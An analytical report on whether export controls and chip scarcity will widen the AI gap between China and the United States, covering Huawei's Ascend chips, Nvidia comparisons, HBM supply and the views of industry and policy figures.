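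The best-known measurement of the combined effect comes from DeepSeek, whose researchers found that an Ascend 910-series chip achieved about 60% of an H100's inference performance, according to DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations identifies the chip as the 910C. It has about 81% of the H100's 16-bit processing power and about 95% of its memory bandwidth, so it was about 26% to 37% slower than its specifications would suggest. The most likely cause is software, though the delay in passing data between the 910C's two dies may have contributed.

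Training is harder for Huawei, because a fault in one chip can stop thousands of others. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips in 2025 but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek has some of the best low-level programmers in China, so its failure is strong evidence that training on Ascend chips was difficult at the time.

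Huawei has been trying to fix the problem. Xu promised to publish most of CANN's source code by the end of 2025, and the 950 can run code written in a style closer to CUDA's. The shortage of Nvidia chips may also help, since Chinese laboratories with no alternative will find and report faults in CANN. Epoch AI thought this process was only beginning in 2026 and that CANN was still years behind.

### McGuire's comparison

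Huawei tried to make up for its weaker chips by making many of them. In a December 2025 comparison for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire tested whether it could make enough. He multiplied the TPP of each company's chips, taken from the roadmaps Nvidia and Huawei published that year, by the number of chips he expected each company to produce.

McGuire had reasonably good production figures for Nvidia, whose chief executive had said it would make four to five million AI chips in 2025. He assumed 4.5 million, growing by half in each of the next two years. Huawei's production was much less certain. The US Commerce Department had put it at 200,000 chips for 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans had said 300,000 to 400,000, so he ran two scenarios.

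| | Huawei chips, 2025 | Huawei chips, 2026 | Huawei chips, 2027 | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | Under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
| High case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |

In the high case for 2026, Huawei makes a million 910Cs with a TPP of 12,800 each and a million 950s with a TPP of 8,000 each. Their combined TPP is 20.8 billion, which would be about 4% of Nvidia's total. Huawei's share falls in both scenarios even though its production doubles every year, because Nvidia makes more chips each year and each generation is several times more powerful than the last.

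McGuire was arguing for keeping the export controls, and his estimates rely heavily on guesses about Huawei's factories. His median case was too low, judging by Epoch AI's later estimate that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025. That number matches his high case, which he had described as double the highest public estimate. His conclusion holds either way, because even in the high case Huawei's output is a twentieth of Nvidia's.

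The calculation leaves out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, and Google, whose chips would have added about a third to the American total. It uses advertised performance, which overstates what Huawei's chips can do if DeepSeek's test is representative. But TPP understates their usefulness for decode, where bandwidth matters more. Epoch AI guesses that a 950DT will cost about $20,000, against about $40,000 for a B300 with twice the bandwidth. At those prices, a buyer would get the same bandwidth per dollar from either company. The TPP totals therefore overstate the disadvantage of a Chinese company serving a chatbot, provided it can get the chips.

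### Many weak chips in one system

Xu's strategy is to build powerful systems by joining many Ascend chips that are not powerful individually. In March 2025 Huawei launched a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips spread over 16 racks, which its cloud business rents out as CloudMatrix 384. By September it had installed more than 300 of these systems.

The comparable Nvidia product, the NVL72, connects 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, compared with about 400 for a chip in the CloudMatrix. In both systems all the chips can communicate at full speed at once, which is impressive for Huawei across so many racks. Copper cables lose too much signal over the distance between racks, so Huawei had to use optical links, which consume more power and fail more often.

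At 16-bit precision, Huawei's CloudMatrix delivers about 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) and Nvidia's NVL72 about 180. The CloudMatrix has about 1.7 times the processing power but uses 5.3 times as many chips, so it takes about 3.2 of Huawei's 910C chips to match one Blackwell chip. Its lead is larger in total memory bandwidth, which is more than twice the NVL72's.

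Huawei's system also uses far more electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated that it draws about 559 kilowatts, compared with about 145 for Nvidia's NVL72. For the same amount of computing, Huawei's system needs about 2.3 times as much electricity.

The CloudMatrix's extra electricity costs little compared with its chips. Enough NVL72s to match one CloudMatrix would draw about 242 kilowatts, 317 fewer than the CloudMatrix itself. Running the CloudMatrix all year would therefore take about 2.8 million extra kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $220,000 at an illustrative 8 cents each. Its 384 chips would cost $7.7 million at $20,000 apiece. Cheaper Chinese electricity reduces the extra cost further. The availability of electricity probably matters more than its price, since an American company may have to wait for a grid connection, and the Council on Foreign Relations lists electricity generation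 among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States.

Cheap power does not change the figure of 3.2 chips, however. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei put every chip in his high case into these systems, it could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix machines and about 600 of their larger successors by 2027. Nvidia could build almost 300,000 racks in the same period.

The successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is meant to join 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips and fill 160 cabinets. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Rubin system that Nvidia was planning for 2026. That system contains 72 chips, so Huawei would use about 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the computing power. By Huawei's figures, one Rubin chip has about 17 times the computing power of an Ascend 950DT.

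A system this large also cannot give every pair of chips a fast connection. Huawei links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, and data crossing between distant chips shares links that may be congested. Programmers therefore have to keep most of the traffic local, which is easier with some models than others. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its many sections, or experts, for each piece of text, and engineers can spread the experts over many chips that exchange very small messages. Several leading Chinese laboratories build such models, so Huawei's approach may work better for them than you would expect from comparing single chips. Epoch AI found too few results from real workloads to tell whether it does.

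### Models trained on Chinese chips

In January 2026 the best new example of a model trained wholly on Chinese chips was GLM-Image, an image generator. The start-up Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, said it had trained the model entirely on Huawei's Ascend hardware, and eWEEK's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip* (2026) reported this the day before CNBC released the Hassabis interview. Huawei had also trained its own Pangu language models on Ascend chips, and *OSUM-Pangu* (2026) describes a speech model that researchers later built on a Pangu model. Hassabis probably did not have any of these models in mind when he spoke of a gap of months.

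Z.ai's next language model, GLM-5, was a stronger candidate. According to the article *GLM-5*, it scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The article also relays a report that Z.ai trained the model entirely on Ascend chips, but this claim is doubtful. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* notes that Z.ai's technical paper describes optimising the model for Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chips, which a company can do after training a model on Nvidia's. TechInsights (2026) reported in April that DeepSeek V4 ran on Huawei chips, but that also doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train it.

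The clearest case is LongCat-2.0, which the food delivery company Meituan released on 30 June 2026. Meituan said it had trained the model from scratch on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens.

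Meituan rated LongCat-2.0 as comparable to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, according to The Next Web's *China's Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* reports that the model scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a hard programming test. That was ahead of Gemini's 54.2% and about level with the 58.6% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but well behind the 69.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 88.9%, while all the American models in the comparison scored above 91%. Meituan ran its own model's tests and took many of its rivals' scores from their makers, so small differences mean little. Still, a company outside China's leading group had trained a model within several months of the frontier without Nvidia chips.

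Meituan may have needed a lot of Chinese chips to train LongCat-2.0. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text, which comes to about 10 trillion trillion operations for this model. Meituan says pretraining took "millions of accelerator-days". If that means two million, each accelerator averaged about 58 trillion operations a second, or 7% of a 910C's theoretical maximum. The share would be 14% if Meituan counted each of a 910C's two dies separately. Well-run Nvidia clusters often reach 30% or more. The rule leaves out some of the computation, especially for long texts, so these figures are only a rough indication that much of Chinese chips' capacity still goes unused in training.

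Meituan has not said whose chips it used. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* explains that outsiders inferred they were 910Cs from technical clues, such as 64 gigabytes of memory per die. If that inference is right, many of the processors in Meituan's "domestic" cluster may have come from TSMC and the memory from South Korea. LongCat-2.0 shows that Chinese engineers can train a strong model on chips designed in China, but not that Chinese factories can supply the hardware.

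### Production and memory by December 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together, the 2026 chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to about 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total is a little under 4% of Nvidia's, close to McGuire's high case. Epoch AI thinks it could be 6% at most.

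Half of Huawei's total, about 750,000 chips, are 950PRs, which do not need true HBM. Another 430,000 are 910Cs, which use up the foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025. The remaining 320,000 are 950DTs. Chinese factories supply the memory for about 240,000 of these, and smugglers supply it for the rest. These numbers are uncertain, especially those for smuggling, which Epoch AI inferred from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. If the estimate is roughly right, China makes the HBM for only about one in six of Huawei's chips.

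The 950PR arrived on time, but the first product to use it, the Atlas 350, falls short of Huawei's roadmap. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* lists 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations a second, compared with the 2,000 trillion Huawei had promised, and slightly less memory and bandwidth than promised. The card draws 600 watts, according to TrendForce. Almost nine cards, drawing more than 5 kilowatts in total, would be needed to match the 4-bit speed of one B300, which uses about 1.4 kilowatts.

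Huawei had enough demand to sell every chip it managed to make. In early October, ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) relayed Xu's claim that Ascend sales in China had overtaken Nvidia's, though this was easier to achieve because Nvidia had already lost its market there.

Memory remained scarce through the autumn. According to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume at the end of November, and Huawei was shipping chips with own-brand HBM without saying who made it. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, cites a report by The Information that Huawei had told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves.

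The same report describes how smugglers get HBM into China. US rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether a finished chip can be exported depends on its processor. One smuggler therefore designs processors too weak for any data centre and has packaging companies attach HBM to them. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of one unit of HBM3E had risen in a year from several hundred dollars to about $4,000. The report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and doesn't give the amount of HBM smuggled. If the broker's price is accurate, the eight to twelve units needed for a 960DT with 288 gigabytes would cost $32,000 to $48,000, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to charge for a complete 950DT.

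Huawei is also working on its own memory. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reported on 27 November that Huawei would disclose a design with twice as many data connections per unit area as the chips Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce. A good design would help only if a Chinese factory could make it in quantity.

Huawei has also added a smaller system to its plans. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* describes an Atlas 960E with up to 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, about a quarter of the 15,488 that Xu announced for the Atlas 960 in 2025. It would replace 48,000 separate optical modules with 5,500 optical units placed close to the chips, which could reduce the power and reliability problems of connecting so many chips.

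Chinese HBM production should grow quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei can get domestically in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia will also get much more computing power out of each gigabyte over the same period. Using only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei would produce the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. To get around SMIC's limits, Huawei plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It introduced this in a phone chip in 2026 and does not expect to use it in an Ascend chip until 2030.

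## The view that scarce computing power will widen the gap

In January 2026 Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia in total computing power, yet Hassabis put the best Chinese models only about six months behind the American ones. One explanation is that chips take time to affect models, so the shortage had hardly begun to show and the gap would widen once American laboratories were using their newest chips. An investor, several policy analysts, the head of Anthropic and some heads of Chinese laboratories have made all or part of this argument.

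### Why the effect should come late

A company must order and install chips, try out ideas, and train and test a model before anyone can compare it with its rivals. That can easily take a year or more, so a comparison made today reflects chips bought some time ago. In December 2025 most of the largest known clusters still ran on Hopper chips, although Nvidia was already selling Blackwell. Chinese laboratories also had Hopper chips, in the weakened H800 and H20 versions. The models Hassabis was judging therefore came largely from a period when both countries were training on the same generation of hardware.

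The argument also depends on American data centres continuing to grow faster than Chinese ones. With more chips, a laboratory can train larger models and test more ideas before choosing which to use. It can also serve more customers, whose payments help buy more chips. AI now does part of AI research, so a laboratory with a good model and enough chips to run many copies of it can build its next model sooner. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, expects progress to become "non-linear" for this reason, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*.

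A shortage of compute widens the gap only if the shortage gets worse. If American companies have four times as much compute as Chinese ones, and both double theirs every year, China will always reach each American level of compute two years late. The chip roadmaps suggest that the ratio of American to Chinese compute will grow. Even in McGuire's high case, Huawei's output falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. But those figures leave out the imported, rented and smuggled Nvidia chips that Chinese laboratories also use, which could keep the ratio from growing as fast as the roadmaps imply.

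### Clode, Sheehan and McGuire

Richard Clode, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Janus Henderson, made the forecast most directly. Speaking on CNBC's *The China Connection* a week before the network released its Hassabis interview, he said he suspected that the two countries would diverge as superior American infrastructure made American models more capable "in years to come". He concluded that "we're probably at peak relative Chinese AI capability", Gülen reports. Clode was accepting that the gap was small and predicting that it would not get smaller. His forecast is useful mainly because it is clear enough to be tested against later events. However, he hedged both statements, and the quoted remarks contain no figures. Fund managers may also own shares in the companies they discuss.

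Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had a less obvious stake. He estimated that a Chinese company matches the best new American model roughly six to 18 months after its release, which puts Hassabis's six months at the bottom of his range. *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) quotes him as saying that the trend towards larger, "more compute-intensive models tends to favor the U.S." because of its better access to chips. That advantage would matter less if laboratories found ways to improve models without much extra computation.

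Sheehan also thought that selling the H200 would erode some of the advantage. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official behind the Huawei comparison, made this his main argument. He told Tuquero that export controls were "the only lever that the U.S. government has to slow China down". In his paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, he argued that China's computing shortage would worsen even if its factories made more chips every year, because its need for compute was growing exponentially as models advanced. In his scenario, China would receive three million H200s in 2026. That would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, and it could use the chips to build some of the world's largest AI data centres.

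If the controls work with a delay, relaxing them in January 2026 gave up their benefit just as it was about to arrive. McGuire called Trump's decision "a transformational moment for U.S. technology policy", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). When the Commerce Department published the detailed rule, McGuire called it strategically incoherent and unenforceable. IAPS expected even the roughly 890,000 chips that the rule might allow to seriously boost China's most advanced AI.

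McGuire's phrase "the only lever" is too strong, since the United States can also try to stop Chinese companies from learning from American models. But his evidence on production supports the weaker claim that chips are the part of AI development China has most trouble producing for itself. That evidence cannot establish how many months of progress a given number of chips would provide, and the case for his policy depends on that figure as much as on Huawei's output.

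### Amodei's case against selling chips

Dario Amodei opposed the sales for a similar reason. In an interview at Davos on 20 January, he said that shipping the chips would be "a big mistake" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026)). He also said the United States was "many years ahead of China" in making chips, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). If he was right, chips were the input China would find hardest to replace, so the United States had the most reason to withhold them.

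Amodei also had a safety reason. When asked, in effect, why his company could not slow down to the longer timetable Hassabis preferred, he said it had "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", according to The AI Daily Brief. A bigger lead would give American laboratories more room for caution. This is an argument for widening the gap deliberately, whereas Clode forecast that it would widen anyway.

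A lead of many years in chips is hard to reconcile with adversaries moving at a similar pace, unless that lead has yet to show up in the models. Amodei's argument therefore depends on this delay as much as Clode's does. His comparison with nuclear weapons shows how dangerous he thinks the technology is, but not how much difference the H200 would make.

Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would gain commercially if they had fewer chips. But Nvidia, which would profit from selling them chips, had agreed two months earlier to invest in Anthropic. eWeek's *Davos 2026* puts Nvidia and Microsoft's combined planned investment at up to $15 billion. Amodei's sharp criticism of an investor suggests that he believed what he was saying, though that belief also suited Anthropic's interests.

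### What Chinese researchers said in Beijing

On 10 January, six days before CNBC released its interview, several leaders of Chinese AI laboratories met at the AGI-Next conference in Beijing. Tsinghua University organised it with Zhipu, which had just gone public. The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years.

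Asked who would be in front, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called it "a dangerous question". When pressed for a number, he put China's chance at 20% and said even this was "already very optimistic", according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Many reports changed the figure to "less than 20%". Tom's Hardware's *China's $1 billion AI IPO week highlights the limits of capital* repeats a Bloomberg version in which the 20% covers only overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic "with fundamental breakthroughs". That condition was not in the question, and it makes Lin sound more like Hassabis than he did on the day.

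Lin's 20% forecast is also weaker evidence of a widening gap than it appears, because it is consistent with a gap that stays the same. If Chinese laboratories stayed exactly six months behind until 2031, no Chinese company would lead, and his pessimism would have been correct.

Lin's account of how companies use their chips is better evidence. He said that American compute might be 10 to 100 times China's, and that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into research on the next generation of models, while Qwen used the vast majority of its own just to meet its delivery commitments. If an American laboratory had ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and used half of them for research while the Chinese one used a tenth, it would have 50 times as much compute for research. These shares are invented, but they show why comparing total compute may understate the problem Lin described.

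Lin knew firsthand how Qwen used its chips but could only infer what happened inside OpenAI. He may also have complained publicly about the shortage in the hope that his employer would fix it. But predicting that his own company would probably not win was bad publicity for it, so he is more believable than most of the speakers in this debate.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned that the gap "might still be widening", even though Chinese companies had released a string of strong models that anyone could download. Much of the coverage put this next to Lin's remarks about chips. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, for example, moves from Tang's warning to limited computing capacity and export controls. But Tang's own reason was that most American models are closed, so Chinese developers who compared only open models were overestimating how well they were doing.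 He also doubted the value of scaling. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* translates him as calling it the dumbest way to raise the upper limit of intelligence, and he wanted laboratories to measure how much they gained for each unit of resources. If gains from scaling are fading, as he thought, extra American chips will bring smaller and smaller improvements.

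Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tencent, disagreed with Lin about the odds. He thought the chance of a Chinese company leading was "quite high", because Chinese teams reproduce new discoveries quickly and often improve on them. He named lithography machines and the software for Chinese chips as bottlenecks, but he spoke of compute conditionally, with an "if". He thought it mattered more that too few people in China were willing to take very risky bets. Tom's Hardware wrote that peers at Tencent and Zhipu had echoed Lin's comments, which is accurate for Yao's worry about chip production but not for his forecast. Speakers at the conference agreed that China was short of compute, but not that the shortage would decide the outcome.

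### Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors

Liang Wenfeng gives the most detailed Chinese version of the argument. He spoke to prospective investors in DeepSeek on 20 May 2026, and minutes of the meeting became public in late July, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*. In the minutes, Liang says the biggest gap with the United States is in resources, and he attributes the differences in talent, models and applications to computing power.

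DeepSeek has not confirmed that the minutes are genuine. However, Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company suspended its next funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. His reaction suggests that the minutes were not invented, although the circulating versions could contain errors.

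The two reports differ on the size of the lag. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* puts DeepSeek's own lag at about 12 to 18 months. Li's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (2026) puts the lag for Chinese AI as a whole at six to 18 months, the same range as Sheehan's. Both can be right if DeepSeek was behind the best Chinese company in May. In either case, Liang was more pessimistic than Hassabis.

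According to Zhang's report, DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and most of the hardware had arrived in the previous two months. It had used about a twentieth of the compute of leading American companies to achieve comparable results. Liang said the largest models had roughly 800 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for each piece of text), while the best Chinese models had tens of billions. American companies rarely publish such figures, so the 800 billion is his estimate. The Chinese figure fits Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which has about 48 billion.

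By the same rule of thumb as for LongCat-2.0, DeepSeek would need roughly 170 trillion trillion operations to train a model of that size (800 billion active parameters) on as many tokens (35 trillion). If its chips matched the H100 and ran at 30% of their 16-bit maximum, the training would occupy all 20,000 for about 11 months, leaving none for experiments or customers. DeepSeek could shorten the run with 8-bit arithmetic, but an American laboratory with 20 times as many chips could finish the same job in under three weeks.

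More hardware was coming, but not enough to change the situation. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, equal to about 8,000 H100s in 16-bit performance. According to the minutes, Huawei was limited more by production capacity than by the quality of its technology, which matches the evidence from its supply chain.

The delivery dates also show that the delay can hide Chinese gains as well as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 model was already out in April, so chips that arrived between late March and late May can have contributed little or nothing to it. V4 therefore shows what DeepSeek could do with far fewer chips than it had by the end of May.

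DeepSeek aimed to cut its own lag to three to six months despite the restrictions, and Liang did not predict that the gap would widen. He was raising money at the time, which gave him reason both to present the problem as one that money and chips could solve and to promise that DeepSeek would catch up. Asked in the same meeting about post-training, the stage that shapes a trained model's behaviour, he said the gap came mainly from high-quality data labelled by hand. American companies had started earlier and with more chips, but DeepSeek was already expanding its labelling as fast as it could, and according to The Low Down, he said that neither money nor chips determined that pace. He expected China to have largely solved the problem within a year. If closing this gap mainly takes time, compute is unlikely to explain every difference between American and Chinese models.

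### Whether scarcity discourages risky research

Hassabis blamed China's lack of breakthroughs mostly on mentality, but a shortage of chips can also make a laboratory cautious. In Lin's account, for example, the Qwen team must use most of its computing power to serve customers, which leaves little for trying ideas that will probably fail.

Liang's evidence on this point mostly supports Hassabis. When an investor asked how DeepSeek divided its resources between certain and uncertain goals, he said that exploratory research required very few chips, but did require ideas and many people thinking about the problem. He compared it to a lucky dip that anyone can reach into. This is consistent with the history of the transformer.

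But testing an idea at full size takes much more computing power. Lin said the Qwen team tested ideas on a small model with 1.8 billion parameters because it did not have enough compute to run every experiment on one with 7 billion. A method that helps only large models would fail such a test, so the team might never discover it. ChinaTalk reports that even at DeepSeek, which lets researchers choose their own projects for about half their working time, they can pursue those projects only when compute is available.

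Liang used to sound much more like Hassabis. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years with the United States, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". He thought Chinese companies had enough capital but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organize talented people for innovation. Yet he also said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Speaking to investors in 2026, he gave the shortage of computing power much more weight, though he still thought that exploratory research depended mainly on ideas.

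DeepSeek's record gives some support to both views. Before 2024, most Chinese companies copied the design of Meta's Llama models. A young DeepSeek researcher instead had an idea for a new form of attention, and the company formed a team that spent months getting it to work. The result, multi-head latent attention, cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of that of the usual design. Larger Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Tencent had plenty of money and faced the same export controls, so scarcity cannot explain why DeepSeek tried something new when most of the others did not.

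DeepSeek, however, had more chips than most Chinese start-ups. It was the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with 10,000 A100 chips, and the analyst Dylan Patel guessed that it had access to more than 50,000 Hopper chips. The later minutes suggest that guess was much too high, but even 10,000 A100s would have let DeepSeek test ideas that most start-ups could not.

Lin suggested that scarcity may help. He said that rich laboratories sometimes waste chips on models that prove useless, while poor ones have to design their algorithms and hardware systems to fit each other. Multi-head latent attention is a good example of this. Such inventions reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, but they may not help China catch up for long, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and an American laboratory can apply the same saving to many more chips.

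Lin and Yao both accepted part of the mentality explanation. Lin thought that wealthy Americans were more willing than wealthy Chinese to back risky ventures, though he saw younger Chinese researchers becoming bolder. Yao said that people in China preferred problems that someone had already shown could be solved. Once pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had been shown to work, Chinese teams were confident of working out the rest within months. He added that OpenAI had started on this kind of work in 2022 and Chinese laboratories in 2023, so the later start might explain some of the difference.

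Most plausibly, mentality affects which ideas Chinese researchers propose, and computing power affects how many of those ideas get tested at full size. More chips would allow more of these tests but leave the choice of ideas largely unchanged. A chip shortage can therefore slow invention in China without being the main reason that nobody there has produced another breakthrough like the transformer.

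### What would prove the forecast wrong

None of these speakers said exactly how long the delay should be. Clode came closest, since "from here" implies that the gap should have started to grow in 2026. The timing of chip installations also suggests 2026. American companies were installing Blackwell chips in large numbers in 2025 and 2026, and building clusters and training models takes about a year, so the first clear effects should appear in the second half of 2026. By the end of 2027, laboratories should have used those chips for more than one generation of models.

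The forecast would therefore be hard to defend if the American advantage in compute kept growing until the end of 2027 and Chinese models were still about six months behind. Its supporters could reply that the delay was longer than they had thought, but by then the controls, which began in October 2022, would have had more than five years to work. A better reply would be that the controls had loopholes, since Nvidia could legally sell China the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025. That justifies counting from a later date, but only once, because no result could count against the forecast if supporters moved the date after every new restriction.

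A stable gap would be weaker evidence against the forecast if China got around the shortage by importing many H200s or renting more Blackwell chips, because the extra compute could be what kept the gap small. Testing the forecast therefore requires measuring how many chips Chinese laboratories can use, including imported and rented ones, not just how many Huawei makes.

A wider gap could also have other causes. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The article links this to export controls and the state of China's chips and software, but also to a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). If Chinese laboratories lost access to American outputs just as American companies switched on their new chips, we could not tell from the total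 gap which had done more harm.

Comparing companies would give better evidence of the cause. If compute is the main cause, Chinese laboratories with many chips should stay closer to the frontier than those with few, and the gap should widen most for very large models and for services with many users. If distillation matters more, laboratories that had relied heavily on the outputs of American models should lose ground even if they have plenty of chips.

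Reports from earlier in 2026, however, described the gap as narrowing. In July, Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) described the pressure this was putting on American policy. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily belongs to the Chinese state and has an interest in reporting good news. Its figure also compares scores rather than dates, and when the leading models all score near the top of a test, a 3% difference can represent many months of work. If Ahmed's figure of nine months proves accurate, it would be a modest increase on Hassabis's six, at about the time the forecast predicts. It would also still be within the range Sheehan gave in January, before any widening had begun.

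## The view that a gap of months shows the controls do not work

Clode and McGuire thought the chip shortage had not yet had its full effect. Others saw a gap of months, more than three years after the export controls began, as a sign that the controls were not working. This view can mean that the controls failed to slow Chinese AI, that scarcity made Chinese laboratories more efficient, or that shutting out Nvidia gave Huawei a protected market. People often make all three complaints together, but they are hard to reconcile. Scarcity can have made Chinese engineers more efficient only if the controls made chips scarce, in which case the controls had some effect.

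### Huang, Sacks and Mensch

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, gave the smallest estimate of the gap. On the BG2 podcast in September 2025, he ridiculed the idea that China was two or three years behind and said, "They're nanoseconds behind us." In The Singju Post's transcript, he says this just after dismissing claims that China could never build AI chips and could not manufacture, so he was talking at least partly about hardware. The remark is therefore weak evidence about the gap between models. It is also hard to reconcile with his statement that the Americans were "way ahead on chips". In Neowin's fuller version of that quotation, he puts China "well ahead of us on energy" and level on infrastructure and AI models.

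In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that China had "plenty of chips" and most of the world's AI researchers. According to the interview notes in *YouTube Research · April 19, 2026* (2026), he thought the controls had only moved China's bottleneck from chips to energy, which China has in abundance. He said a Chinese company could "gang up" older chips in the country's empty "ghost data centers", because AI work divides well among many processors. His example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found security flaws in every major operating system. He said Anthropic had trained it on a "fairly mundane amount" of ordinary computing capacity, which China also had.

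Huawei does link weaker chips together, but it cannot make nearly enough of them to match Nvidia. Even if Huang was right about Mythos, a laboratory also needs compute for experiments, failed runs and customers. Shan and Patel (2026) wrote in October in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", which is hard to reconcile with China having plenty of chips. Huang told BG2 that wanting American industry to grow "doesn't make me wrong". That is true, but he also said Nvidia had once held 95% of the Chinese market, so his company had a lot of business to win back.

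Soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said it was comparable to OpenAI's o1, which had come out about four months earlier. On that basis, he put the American lead at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He gave the same range in June, as Alper (2025) reported in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*. The White House later explained that he was referring to models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind.

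Sacks said DeepSeek had shown that China could advance even with export controls, according to The Japan Times. But he thought the best American chips should not go to China, TrendForce reported. He objected instead to regulation of AI companies at home and to limits on chip sales to friendly countries. His estimate of the gap was about the same as Hassabis's, and he did not think it contradicted the main restriction on China.

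Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, went further at Davos on 22 January 2026. Asked about Amodei's comparison with nuclear weapons, he replied, "It turns out that China does very well without NVIDIA chips." He did not expect access to the chips to help China much, since it could find others. When the interviewer asked whether China was behind, he said, according to the transcript on Dailymotion, "China is not behind the West. I think this is a fairytale." He added that the two were "very much at parity" in AI.

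Mensch cited the progress of open-source models, which he thought were becoming as good as closed ones or better. Mistral sells services built on open models, so this was also an argument for its products. Tang Jie's warning about judging by open models alone also applies. The phrase "without NVIDIA chips" was misleading in January 2026, because Chinese laboratories had trained most of their leading models on Nvidia hardware.

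Neowin took Hassabis's estimate as a sign that China was keeping up despite the chip bans, and called DeepSeek's next release the "litmus test". DeepSeek is a sensible company to examine because Sacks also relied on it and it has published unusually full accounts of how it works.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster.

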